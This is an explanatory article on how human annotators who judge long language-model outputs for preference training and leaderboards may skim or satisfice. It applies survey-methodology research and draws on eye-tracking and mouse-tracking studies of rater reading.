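# Satisficing and careless responding by annotators who judge long model outputs

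## What raters are asked to do, and what satisficing means

Raters, also called annotators or labelers, are asked to read what a language model has written and judge how good it is, often for pay. AI companies use these judgments to train their models and to rank them against each other. Raters do not always read everything they judge. Survey researchers found the same problem with long questionnaires and called it satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough instead of doing the work that an accurate answer needs.

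One well-documented example of the job is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia collected human judgments on more than 40,000 pairs of responses. The rater sees a conversation that ends in a user's prompt, then two responses from different models. The conversation averages 2,638 characters, and each response averages 1,695, a little under 300 words. The rater therefore has roughly 1,000 words to read before the first judgment, and about a quarter more on coding tasks.

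The rater then fills in a form, scoring each response on five five-point scales: correctness and completeness, coherence, simplicity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. The form also has boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or repetition. The rater must justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Finally, the rater picks one of six options, ranging from response 1 is much better to response 2 is much better, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. A seventh option is that neither response is valid. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use a chatbot. At least three people rate each pair independently.

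In an invented example, a user asks for a short Python function that tests whether a year is a leap year, with an explanation of the rule. Response A is 450 words long, with neat headings. It covers the history of the calendar and correctly explains that years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years not divisible by 400. The function comes at the end and tests only for division by four, so it gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. Response B takes 200 words, explains the rule in one plain paragraph, and includes a function that works. A rater who reads as far as the code and can follow it has good reason to choose B, but one who looks only at the top half of the screen will probably prefer A.

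### From a click to a trained model

The choice between A and B is a pairwise preference, used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

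To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it assigns each a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model already scores B one point above A and the rater chose B, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose A instead, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way nearly three times as hard.

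This calculation does not depend on whether the rater ever reached the code. It also leaves out most of the other information on the form. Lambert notes that the strength of a preference is usually reduced to a chosen-or-rejected signal. Meta used the strength as a margin in training Llama 2, but removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. "Chosen" also means only that a response beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

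The same arithmetic ranks whole models. LMArena, a public website now known as Arena, shows visitors responses from two anonymous models and asks them to vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model converts these votes into a leaderboard. Every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, and the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. A vote from someone who skimmed the responses affects the ranking directly, with no training run in between.

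AI models now supply some of the preference data that once came only from human raters, though how much is unclear for the leading models. Lambert reports that frontier labs still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage and puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000, so buyers have a financial interest in how well raters read.

### Four steps from question to answer

Survey methodologists have a standard account of how people answer questions carefully. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four stages, which later authors usually call comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. The respondent works out what the question means, searches memory for relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the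 available options. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies this account to people who label data for AI and adds that respondents can backtrack, since seeing the options may change how they understand the question.

For the leap-year pair, comprehension means understanding what the user wants (working code and an explanation) and what the client wants from the rater. The second is easy to underestimate. Nvidia's guidelines, for instance, ask raters of code to consider whether a response has enough comments and follows established coding style, in addition to everything asked of other raters.

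Retrieval is the step that differs most between surveys and rating tasks. A survey respondent asked how often she saw a doctor last year searches her memory. A rater's evidence is mostly on the screen, so she has to read both responses to the end, trace what each function does with the year 1900, and perhaps look up the leap-year rule. Memory still matters, because a rater who already knows the rule for century years will find the bug faster. But most of the reading burden, meaning the amount and difficulty of text that one proper judgment requires, falls on this step, and it grows with every paragraph a model adds.

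During integration, the rater weighs considerations against each other, such as a bug that affects 1900 and 2100 against a fuller explanation. During mapping, the rater converts that judgment into ratings. A rater who thinks "B, because the code works, though A teaches more" must decide whether B is slightly better, better or much better, and must also give each response five separate scores. All of these ratings depend on the same reading, so skipping the last third of A affects the correctness score, the helpfulness score and the preference.

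Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with surveys has limits. Survey respondents answer many different questions, mostly about themselves, and then the survey ends, whereas labelers judge things outside themselves, repeat nearly the same task, and often continue until they choose to stop. Findings about questionnaires therefore suggest hypotheses about rating, and researchers have since tested some of these hypotheses on labelers.

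### Weak and strong satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that living things generally look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one available. He called this satisficing, in contrast to optimizing. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, applied the idea to surveys. Survey researchers still use the version Krosnick published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology* in 1991, in which some respondents give a merely satisfactory answer when the best one would take substantial mental effort. He expected this to happen more as the task gets harder and less as the respondent's ability and motivation rise.

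Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. In weak satisficing, respondents complete all four steps of answering, but less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, they interpret the question superficially, skip retrieval and judgment, and pick an answer that looks reasonable. They may search the question's wording for a cue to an answer that is easy to select and, if necessary, defend. If they find no cue, they choose arbitrarily. Krosnick treats optimizing and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum.

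A weak satisficer judging the leap-year pair reads most of A, skims B, sees that each response contains a function, and assumes both functions work. A strong satisficer notices that A is longer and has headings, and chooses it. Length and headings are surface cues, features that anyone can see without careful reading. They fit Krosnick's description closely because they are easy to defend. A rater could truthfully write "Response A is more detailed and better organized," and most rating forms would accept that as a justification.

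Krosnick listed six behaviours that satisficing may produce. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019), a review of 141 articles, classifies them as weak or strong satisficing.

| Behaviour in a survey | Form | Counterpart when rating A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first option that seems reasonable | Weak | Reading A, finding it acceptable, and choosing it after a glance at B |
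| Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Weak | Believing A's statement that its function handles any year, or confirming a score that the screen suggests |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | Leaving each scale at its default or midpoint |
| Failing to differentiate between the things rated | Strong | Giving A a 4 for correctness, coherence and helpfulness alike |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Using a "tie" or "neither is valid" option to avoid the comparison |
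| Answering at random | Strong | Clicking A or B without looking at either |

Of Krosnick's forms of satisficing, endorsing the status quo applies least well to rating model outputs. He had in mind questions about whether a policy should change, and the only real equivalent on a rating form is whatever the screen shows at the start.

Careful raters can also produce each behaviour in the table, because some responses deserve a 4 on every scale and some pairs really are tied. Krosnick and Alwin faced this problem with data from a 1980 national survey of American adults, in which almost ten percent of respondents gave thirteen desirable qualities in a child exactly the same importance rating. Some of those people may have thought that all thirteen mattered equally. The survey did not measure effort directly, so the researchers had to assume that identical ratings partly reflected a lack of it.

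Partial reading is just as ambiguous. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded which words raters uncovered with a mouse as they compared two responses. They interpret low word coverage, the share of words a reader measurably dwelt on, as a possible sign of either careless reading or an easy decision. For example, a rater could rightly reject response B after one line if it were in the wrong language. Stopping early is satisficing only when the unread part could have changed the answer, as it could have in the leap-year pair.

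### Other reasons for the same click

Suppose five raters all choose output A. One of them, a satisficer, read the headings and the explanation, trusted the code without checking it, and gave a verdict that seemed sensible. The other four may have chosen A for quite different reasons.

Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, define careless responding, also known as insufficient effort responding, as failing to read the content of an item or to give it sufficient attention. This definition covers some satisficing. A narrower sense is more useful for rating work, in which careless raters answer without regard to the content at all, for example by clicking on the left-hand response because it is nearest to the cursor. If the two responses were swapped, such a rater would still click on the left, while a satisficer who had chosen a response for its headings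 would follow them to the other side of the screen. The two behaviors overlap when someone satisfices by answering at random.

Another rater may read everything, find the bug, and still honestly prefer A, since the function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 and a beginner may learn more from A's explanation. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference labels are judgments, unlike the known answers in a mathematical dataset, and two reasonable raters may differ. The same person may also judge a pair differently the second time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the figure reflects any inattention as well as changes of mind, but it is a reason not to treat every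 inconsistent label as a sign of laziness.

A rater who lacks expertise can read every line of A and still miss the bug because she doesn't understand the code. She may also take A's confident tone as evidence that A is correct. Reading more carefully would not help, so Wang and colleagues required work experience in software engineering from the people who rated code, and a relevant degree from those who rated science and mathematics.

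The last of the five raters pasted both responses into a chatbot and submitted its verdict. That is fraud, because the client paid for a person's judgment and the rater misrepresented where the judgment came from. Inventing a qualification to get onto the project would also be fraud. A fraudulent label can still be accurate. In this case, a good chatbot would probably have spotted the bug and chosen B.

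The reward model receives five identical labels, but their causes call for very different remedies. A shorter task may help the satisficer but won't help the rater who cannot read code. Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority may remove some careless ones, but also some who read more closely than their colleagues. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgments on each pair and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Their rule does not distinguish between these two cases. It also helps explain the high agreement in the finished dataset (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), because they calculated agreement after the filtering. Even without filtering, high agreement would be weak evidence of careful reading, because three raters who all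 stop before the code will agree on A.

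## Predicting when raters will cut corners

Before collecting any labels, a client can estimate how tempted raters will be to cut corners. Survey researchers usually start with task difficulty, ability and motivation, the three factors Krosnick named in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991).

### Difficulty, ability and motivation

All three terms are broad. According to *Survey Research*, difficulty includes the work of interpreting a question and recalling the information needed to answer it, along with distractions and the pace of the interview. Ability includes both general mental skill and practice at thinking about the topic, so a working Python programmer has more ability to judge the leap-year pair than a brilliant historian. Motivation depends on whether a person enjoys thinking, cares about the topic and expects the answers to be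 useful, and it drops with fatigue.

Roberts and colleagues write Krosnick's proposal as a ratio:

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

The a's are weights. The formula can predict whether satisficing becomes more or less likely, but no one could calculate a probability from it, because ability and motivation have no natural units and nothing keeps the result below 1. The weights merge into a single constant in the ratio, so they can't make motivation count for more than ability.

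The formula makes one testable claim, that its factors multiply. Suppose a short pair of responses has a difficulty of 1 and a long pair a difficulty of 2. For a rater whose ability and motivation multiply to 1, the longer text raises the ratio from 1 to 2. For a tired rater with half the motivation, it raises the ratio from 2 to 4. If the factors added instead, the longer text would have the same effect on both raters. Krosnick thought the factors were more likely to multiply. If they do, a client who can shorten only some of the work would reduce satisficing more by shortening the tired raters' share.

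### What the survey tests found

The first tests supported the prediction about ability better than the one about motivation. In the 1980 survey on desirable qualities in a child, Krosnick and Alwin found that people with more education varied their ratings more. The correlation was 0.25 among 466 respondents, so education accounted for about 6% of the differences between people. They also expected parents to answer questions about children more carefully than non-parents, but parents varied their ratings no more than anyone else.

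*Satisficing in Surveys: Initial Evidence* (Krosnick, Narayan and Smith, 1996) reports that people with more limited cognitive skills were more swayed by the order of answer options and more inclined to agree with whatever a question asserted, and that less educated people gave more uniform ratings. Researchers can't assign education at random, though, and people with less schooling may agree with an interviewer out of politeness.

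*Survey Research* collects further results, and those on wording are the most relevant to long outputs. A study from around 1950 found stronger order effects in longer questions with harder words, but one from 1986 found no relationship between order effects and the number of words. Both studied survey questions, which are much shorter than long model outputs. On motivation, respondents satisficed more toward the end of a questionnaire, as the theory predicts. Yet people who considered a topic unimportant were no more prone to order effects or automatic agreement than those who cared about it.

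The review by Roberts and colleagues gives the best overall count. Difficulty had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 78 studies that examined it, motivation in 39 of 57, and ability in 39 of 64. Some of those effects were in the opposite direction from what satisficing theory predicts. For order effects, 22 articles reported results that fit the theory and 6 reported results that contradicted it. For non-differentiation, which means giving different things the same or nearly the same rating, 15 articles fit the theory and 12 contradicted it. The theory therefore has weaker support for non-differentiation, even though a row of identical scores is one of the easiest warning signs to look for in rating work.

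The evidence that the factors multiply is weaker still. Sixty-four studies examined more than one factor and so could have tested for a combined effect, and 32 reported one. The others may have tested for one and found nothing, or may not have tested. The factors may also influence each other. *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions*, published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2020, points out that researchers have paid little attention to how difficult tasks affect respondents' motivation. If difficult tasks discourage raters, a client who lengthens the text changes both the difficulty and motivation terms of the ratio.

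Motivation is the least reliably measured of the three. When two of the reviewers independently coded the same article, they agreed only two-thirds of the time on whether it had measured motivation. Only 4 of the 141 studies examined incentives, so a client can learn little about pay from this literature.

*Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* found that the links between poor answering and age or education changed from one survey to the next, and concluded that the survey and its questions may matter more than the respondent's cognitive ability. If the same is true of rating, a client may gain more from fixing the task than from testing the raters. In *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017) found that people reporting sums of money rounded more when questions were harder and when their ability or motivation was lower.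 Using financial records reduced rounding. A button that runs the code in both responses might help a rater in the same way.

### Reading and answering under a heavy load

Most of these studies infer effort from answers. Eye-tracking is more direct because it records where people look. *Eye-Tracking Data* (Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2008) found that survey respondents seldom looked at definitions that were one mouse click away and paid little attention to answer options that were not initially visible. Some respondents took these shortcuts much more than others.

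*Lost in the crowd?* used a task more like a pairwise preference. Its 32 participants chose between a conventional treatment, a complementary one, or neither, while an eye-tracker recorded which attributes of the treatments they looked at. With three attributes, 88% to 100% of participants looked at every attribute at least once, depending on the medical condition in the question. With eight, only about half did. Part of that drop would occur even if participants were equally careful, because someone with a fixed chance of overlooking each attribute is more likely to miss at least one when there are eight than when there are three. Whatever the cause, the overlooked attribute may be the one that should have decided the choice.

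Long questionnaires also seem to tire people. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009, *Public Opinion Quarterly*) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and shuffled the blocks of questions, so that the same question came early for some respondents and late for others. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. The shuffling rules out the possibility that the later questions were just duller.

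A newer experiment found no such effect. Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025), in *Surely Shorter is Better?*, sent 4,000 Austrian households a questionnaire expected to take either 35 or 50 minutes. The shorter version drew slightly more replies (38% against 34%), but the quality of the answers was about the same. Respondents skipped an average of 3.2 of 121 questions in the short version and 3.4 in the long one, and they varied their ratings equally on 21 items near the end. The two results are compatible, because both of Hanson's questionnaires were long enough that any tiredness may have set in before the 35-minute mark, and every household received cash in advance with a voucher to follow.

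A longer model response gives raters more to read for each question, but the experiments on questionnaire length varied the number of questions. They are therefore a better guide to the effects of a long rating session than to the effects of a long response.

### From questionnaires to rating jobs

The case for applying survey research to labeling rests on the similarity between answering a survey and labeling data. Eckman and colleagues argue that a labeling screen looks and works much like a web survey. In both, a person reads a prompt, considers some options and picks one, on a matter of fact or opinion. Both also need a suitable mix of people and answers that capture their real judgment. If the mental steps are similar, the familiar faults of survey answers should also appear in labels.

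In a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues, labelers randomly assigned to different screen designs marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Asking the two questions on separate screens produced more labels of both kinds than asking them together, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) reports that, across five designs, the share of tweets labeled offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share labeled hate speech from 27% to 34%. The experiment shows that screen design changes the labels, but it doesn't prove that satisficing was the reason, because a yes/no question on its own screen may also encourage people to say yes. Tweets, unlike long model outputs, are also short enough that nearly everyone can read them to the end.

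With those cautions, the three factors translate into features of a rating job as follows.

| Feature of the job | Factor it affects | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | Difficulty; motivation as fatigue builds | More skimming as responses grow |
| Technical content | Difficulty | More trust in code or formulas that the rater hasn't traced |
| Number of questions per pair | Difficulty and motivation | More copying of one overall impression across the scales |
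| Expertise | Ability | Less satisficing in the rater's own field, and little protection outside it |
| Pay per item | Motivation | A reward for speed |
| Pay per hour | Motivation | No reward for speed, unless there is a quota |
| Feedback | Motivation | More care if raters learn that someone checks |
| Belief that the work matters | Motivation | More care, though survey results on topic importance are disappointing |

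Some rows have better support than others. For feedback, Eckman and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which prompts about speeding slowed respondents down without making them quit. The ratio also leaves out one effect of the number of questions. When a "yes" triggers follow-up questions, some survey respondents learn to say "no" to avoid them, which is called motivated misreporting. A rating form that requires an explanation for every fault gives raters the same reason to report no faults.

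The differences between the two jobs weaken the analogy. Repetition, for instance, makes the task easier through practice, but it also causes boredom, which reduces the wish to do the task well. Krosnick's ratio can't be used to predict which effect will be larger. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues in which labelers were less likely to flag a tweet as hateful or offensive the later it appeared. The study's design left it unclear whether the labelers were tired or had changed their standard after seeing worse tweets.

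A client can sometimes catch a shortcut that would go unnoticed in a survey, where researchers can rarely check how a respondent feels about a policy. If the rater judged a leap-year function, for example, anyone can run it with the year 1900.

A tired rater who is free to stop may log off, in which case fatigue reduces the number of labels but not their accuracy. A rater who needs the money has a reason to keep going. The people still working in the fourth hour may therefore be the most enthusiastic or those who most need the money, and a chart of average quality over time would average the two groups together.

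### A reading budget

A client can estimate a task's reading time from its word count. A 150-word prompt and two 600-word responses come to 1,350 words. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading-rate studies put the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At a rounded rate of 240, one full reading takes 5.6 minutes. A fast reader at 300 words a minute needs 4.5 minutes, and someone reading dense technical text at 180 needs 7.5. These times exclude rereading, checking facts and filling in the form.

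Whether raters can spend those minutes and still earn enough depends on the pay per pair. The rates below are invented and assume a rater who wants to earn $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute.

| Pay per pair | Hourly earnings if the rater reads everything | Time per pair at $15 an hour | Share of the text readable in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $5.33 | 2 minutes | 36% |
| $1.00 | $10.67 | 4 minutes | 71% |
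| $1.50 | $16.00 | 6 minutes | 100%, with 22 seconds left |

Fifty cents pays for enough time to read the prompt and a little over half of the first response. Even $1.50 is too little if the rater must also fill in a form. Nvidia's form, for example, required at least 50 words of justification for each response. Typing 100 words for two responses at 40 words a minute adds two and a half minutes, which lowers the rater's earnings to about $11 an hour. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report that many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage, so budgets this tight are probably common.

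Raters paid by the hour don't lose money by taking time to read, but a quota can still penalize them for it. A quota of twenty pairs an hour allows three minutes for each, enough to read 720 words. Even without a quota, a rater who read without a break for eight hours would cover 85 pairs and about 115,000 words, the length of a long novel, and few people could read the last pairs as attentively as the first.

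A client can work out from the budget whether raters had enough paid time to read the full output, but not whether the task required them to. If the deciding error could be anywhere in the text and the client pays for two minutes when a full reading takes longer, raters who need to earn $15 an hour will read only part of it.

### When there is no settled preference to report

Giving raters more time and money would not make every label stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled preference to record. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who has never repaid a loan. Of two 80-word responses, one recommends a firm refusal and the other a small gift. A rater could read both twice and think hard, yet choose the refusal on Monday and the gift on Friday.

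The argument draws on two older lines of research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers asked them the same political question at different times. Researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who have no opinion but respond anyway, to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. The other line concerns constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, people will choose one option over another and then score the rejected option higher.

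Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, because a non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values. They treat a constructed preference as partly informative. If a rater picks the refusal in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. They accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, so their argument applies more to judgments of harm, tone or political neutrality than to the leap-year function. They support the argument with two datasets of human feedback. In one, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show why those raters were inconsistent.

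Changing the effort involved is a better test for satisficing than asking the same question twice, because a satisficer and a careful person with no fixed view may both change their answers when asked again. A client could pay for ten minutes instead of two, cut the responses to a third of their length, or tell raters that someone will discuss their choices with them. Satisficing was probably part of the problem if the answers become more consistent, and probably was not if raters still waver over two 80-word replies with ample time and good pay.

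It also helps to compare the same person's work on different tasks. A rater who changes their verdict on the brother's loan but reliably finds the bug in the leap-year code is evidently reading. If they miss the bug too, they may be skimming both tasks, or they may not know Python, so the checkable task has to be one the rater can do. A record of what the rater read would help as well, because if they covered every line both times and still changed their verdict, lack of reading was not the cause.

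Swapping the order of the responses is harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues list it as a test for satisficing, yet they also cite order effects as evidence that people construct preferences. A rater who always picks the left-hand response to the leap-year question is probably not reading, but one who changes sides on the loan may have read everything and been persuaded by whichever argument came last. Rewording the question distinguishes these cases a little better, because a careful rater who is constructing a preference may respond to the new emphasis, while one who ignores the text should choose as before.

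Every test of a rater's consistency will also miss raters who interpret the criteria differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers every week and still disagree with each other, and the remedy is a clearer definition.

Survey evidence suggests that neither explanation covers every case. *Survey Research* reports that people have offered opinions on obscure and even fictitious subjects, which is hard to explain unless some answers have no opinion behind them. But when researchers pressed people who had claimed to have no opinion, their answers were valid and predicted other things about them. Some of these people apparently had a view but had not yet done the work of finding it. A client who sees unstable labels should therefore try shorter texts and more time on a small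 sample before concluding that the raters have no preference.

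## Measuring how much of a response raters read

A rater's choice reveals little about how much of the response the rater read, so several research teams have recorded reading with laboratory eye-trackers, webcams, or blurred text that people uncover with a mouse. All three methods estimate how many of the words a person read, but they are subject to different errors.

### Eye-trackers, webcams and blurred text

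Readers' eyes pause on a word, usually for 200 to 250 milliseconds, then jump seven to nine letters ahead. Schotter and Dillon (2025), in *A beginner’s guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*, call the pauses fixations and the jumps saccades, and explain that readers take in little or no visual information during a saccade. An eye-tracker records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts, so researchers can work out how long someone looked at each word and in what order.

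Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used this method with people judging pairs of model responses. Each participant first looked at five points on the screen to calibrate the tracker. The tracker took 60 readings a second, and software grouped these into fixations. The researchers used text recognition on screenshots to draw a box around every word, and matched each fixation to the nearest box.

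The matching often puts a fixation on the wrong line because recorded positions drift up or down. A reader who starts a new line jumps back to the left, so when a fixation seemed to move to a different line and also to the right, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues returned it to the previous line. According to *Unknown Word Detection for English as a Second Language (ESL) Learners* (2025), single-spaced 10-point text on a laptop requires accuracy of 0.3 to 0.6 degrees of visual angle, while most eye-trackers achieve between 0.2 and 1.1 degrees.

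Webcams are much cheaper, and raters can use them at home. The usual software, WebGazer, learns to predict where a person is looking from the appearance of their eyes, on the assumption that people look at what they click. *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (2023) gives its typical error as 175 to 210 pixels, or about 4.2 degrees, which is seven to fourteen lines of text on the laptop page just described. *WebQAmGaze* (2023) points out that the software is also less accurate vertically than horizontally, which makes it harder to tell which line a rater is reading. Among ten participants in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024), average accuracy was 20% for the four who wore glasses and 54% for the rest. A webcam can therefore show which response a rater was looking at and roughly which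 part of it, but not which words.

Researchers can track reading without a camera by blurring the text. In the method introduced by *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024), only a small area around the pointer is in focus, so people have to move the mouse to read. The browser logs the pointer's position, and software adds up the time it spent on each word. The software can also separate a first reading from later returns, as in *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025). The clear area has to be small enough to show which word someone is reading but large enough to read comfortably. In *Exploring Mouse Tracking for Reading on Romanian Data*, Popescu and Nisioi (2025) made it 102 pixels wide and set the lines 55 pixels apart to make readers less likely to slip onto the wrong line. Their five volunteers answered about 88% of comprehension questions correctly,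 so people can evidently follow a text this way.

Word-by-word reading times from the mouse correlate well with eye-tracking data for the same English passages, according to *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*. However, people sometimes stop the mouse on individual words and sometimes sweep it along the line at a fairly constant speed, slowing down where the text is difficult. The method slows reading, and the blurring may make people read differently than they would on a normal screen.

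None of these instruments measures understanding. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) tracked people's eye movements as they read single pages in different ways. When checking the spelling, people took longer and skipped fewer words than in regular reading, but they scored lower on comprehension questions. A rater looking for typos could therefore look at almost every word of a response and still understand its argument poorly.

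### PreferRead

The most detailed record of raters at work is PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis and colleagues published in November 2025. It contains 1,000 preference pairs from an existing collection of helpful-assistant conversations. Each of the 300 participants judged ten pairs, and each pair was judged by three people. All participants were native English speakers with an approval rating of at least 95% on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. The text was blurred, and the instructions asked participants to read the conversation and both responses carefully.

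An average item had 356 words, including the prompt, and the longest had 825. Participants earned $3 for a tutorial and ten items. Reading ten average items in full takes about 15 minutes at 240 words a minute, so a rater who read everything at that speed would have earned at most $12 an hour. Mouse tracking also slowed reading. In a pilot, 20 of 68 people commented on the tracking, and seven of them complained, mainly about speed.

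A word counted as covered if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, raters covered 59% of the words in prompts and 55% of those in responses.

| | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 84 | 142 | 130 |
| Average number of words skipped | not reported | 15.6 | 21.7 |
| Share of trials in which raters returned to it | 26.1% | 38.4% | 25.4% |

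The skipped words and the coverage figure don't add up to 100%. If "skipped" meant every word raters didn't cover, the count would be around 60 words per response. De Langis and colleagues must have used a narrower definition, but they don't give it, so the difference between chosen and rejected responses is more informative than either number alone. The position of the skipped words is even more informative. Raters rarely skipped words near the start of a response but skipped them increasingly often toward the end, especially in responses they rejected.

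Raters returned to at least one section in 54% of trials. A visit counted as reading only if it lasted at least a second, which excludes accidental passes of the mouse. Those who went back usually finished on the response they then chose (74%), perhaps as a final check. Raters were no more likely to go back when the two responses were similar in meaning. De Langis and colleagues also traced each rater's reading path, the sequence of moves between the prompt and the two responses. The average path had 2.47 moves, and seeing all three sections takes at least two, so most raters went through the material once and made at most one extra visit. In 18% of trials, they went back and forth between the two responses.

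These figures probably make raters look slightly more thorough than they were. De Langis and colleagues removed the 1.9% of trials with less than 10% coverage. This was reasonable because participants couldn't go back after moving on by accident, but it would also have removed trials that participants clicked through without reading.

### Why coverage never reaches 100%

Raters with a coverage of 55% may have read more than 55% of the text. Schotter and Dillon report that readers' eyes normally skip about 30% of words, most often short, common and predictable ones. Readers skip "the" about half the time and hardly ever skip some long, rare words. They also partly process a skipped word while looking at the word before it.

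The 160-millisecond rule lowers the figure further. Suppose a rater moves the pointer steadily across a response at the average reading speed of 238 words a minute. An average word and the space after it take about 250 milliseconds, or a little over 40 milliseconds per character. A three-letter word then gets about 130 milliseconds, which is too short to count, while a four-letter word just passes. Words of three letters or fewer make up roughly two-fifths of ordinary English text, so this rater would read everything at a normal pace and still have a coverage of about 60%, close to the PreferRead average.

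The calculation shows that the average coverage of PreferRead's raters is compatible with careful reading, though it can't show that they were careful, because reading speed varies. Laboratory data from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their 24 participants all had at least a master's degree and could decline prompts they felt unqualified to judge. They saw one response at a time, and the responses averaged 58 words, about 15 seconds of reading. Even so, their eyes never settled on 51% of the words. That is well above the usual 30%, and some of the excess may come from an inexpensive tracker assigning fixations to the wrong words. Whatever the cause, a project that rejected every rater with coverage below 60% would lose many people who had done the job properly.

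The decline toward the end of a response is better evidence of unread text. Short words occur throughout a text, so normal skipping should affect the last paragraph about as much as the first. A client who records coverage should therefore compare coverage at the beginning and end of each response. A rater who covers 58% of the first quarter and 56% of the last has probably read to the end, whereas one whose coverage falls from 65% to 20% has probably stopped reading partway through.

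### What happens with longer responses

PreferRead provides little evidence about long outputs, because de Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the conversations to reduce the burden on participants. Their longest item was shorter than the average item in Nvidia's HelpSteer3, where the average is roughly 1,000 words. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) included responses long enough to require scrolling. Its dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 question-and-answer tasks completed by 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

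Workers chose a topic they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions. In about half the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker picked the better response. In the rest, the worker scored a single response. The website logged the mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second. To reduce webcam error, the researchers made the text large, spaced the lines widely, and asked workers to calibrate the software by clicking eight buttons around the screen.

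Workers quickly reached the end of short responses and then looked back over what they had read. With longer responses, they spent more of their time on the early part and advanced more slowly. Chang and colleagues sorted the gaze records into typical patterns and found that some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then returned to earlier text, and some barely read the response at all. Workers also got through the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one.

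The dataset understates how often people fail to read. Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below a minimum for how much of the text they looked at or how steadily their gaze stayed on it. Chang and colleagues removed 24 of the 83 workers after checking the summaries that workers wrote of their conversations. This was sensible for their purposes, but the patterns therefore describe mostly workers who passed a reading test. The topics may also have encouraged attention, because workers chose the subjects and asked the questions themselves, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's questions.

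Chang and colleagues mainly tested whether reading behavior could predict which response a worker chose. Models that saw only the question and the two responses were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 64% when it also had gaze and mouse data, such as how far into each response the worker got and how long they spent there. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the gaze data and to 61% without the mouse data, so the mouse data contributed more.

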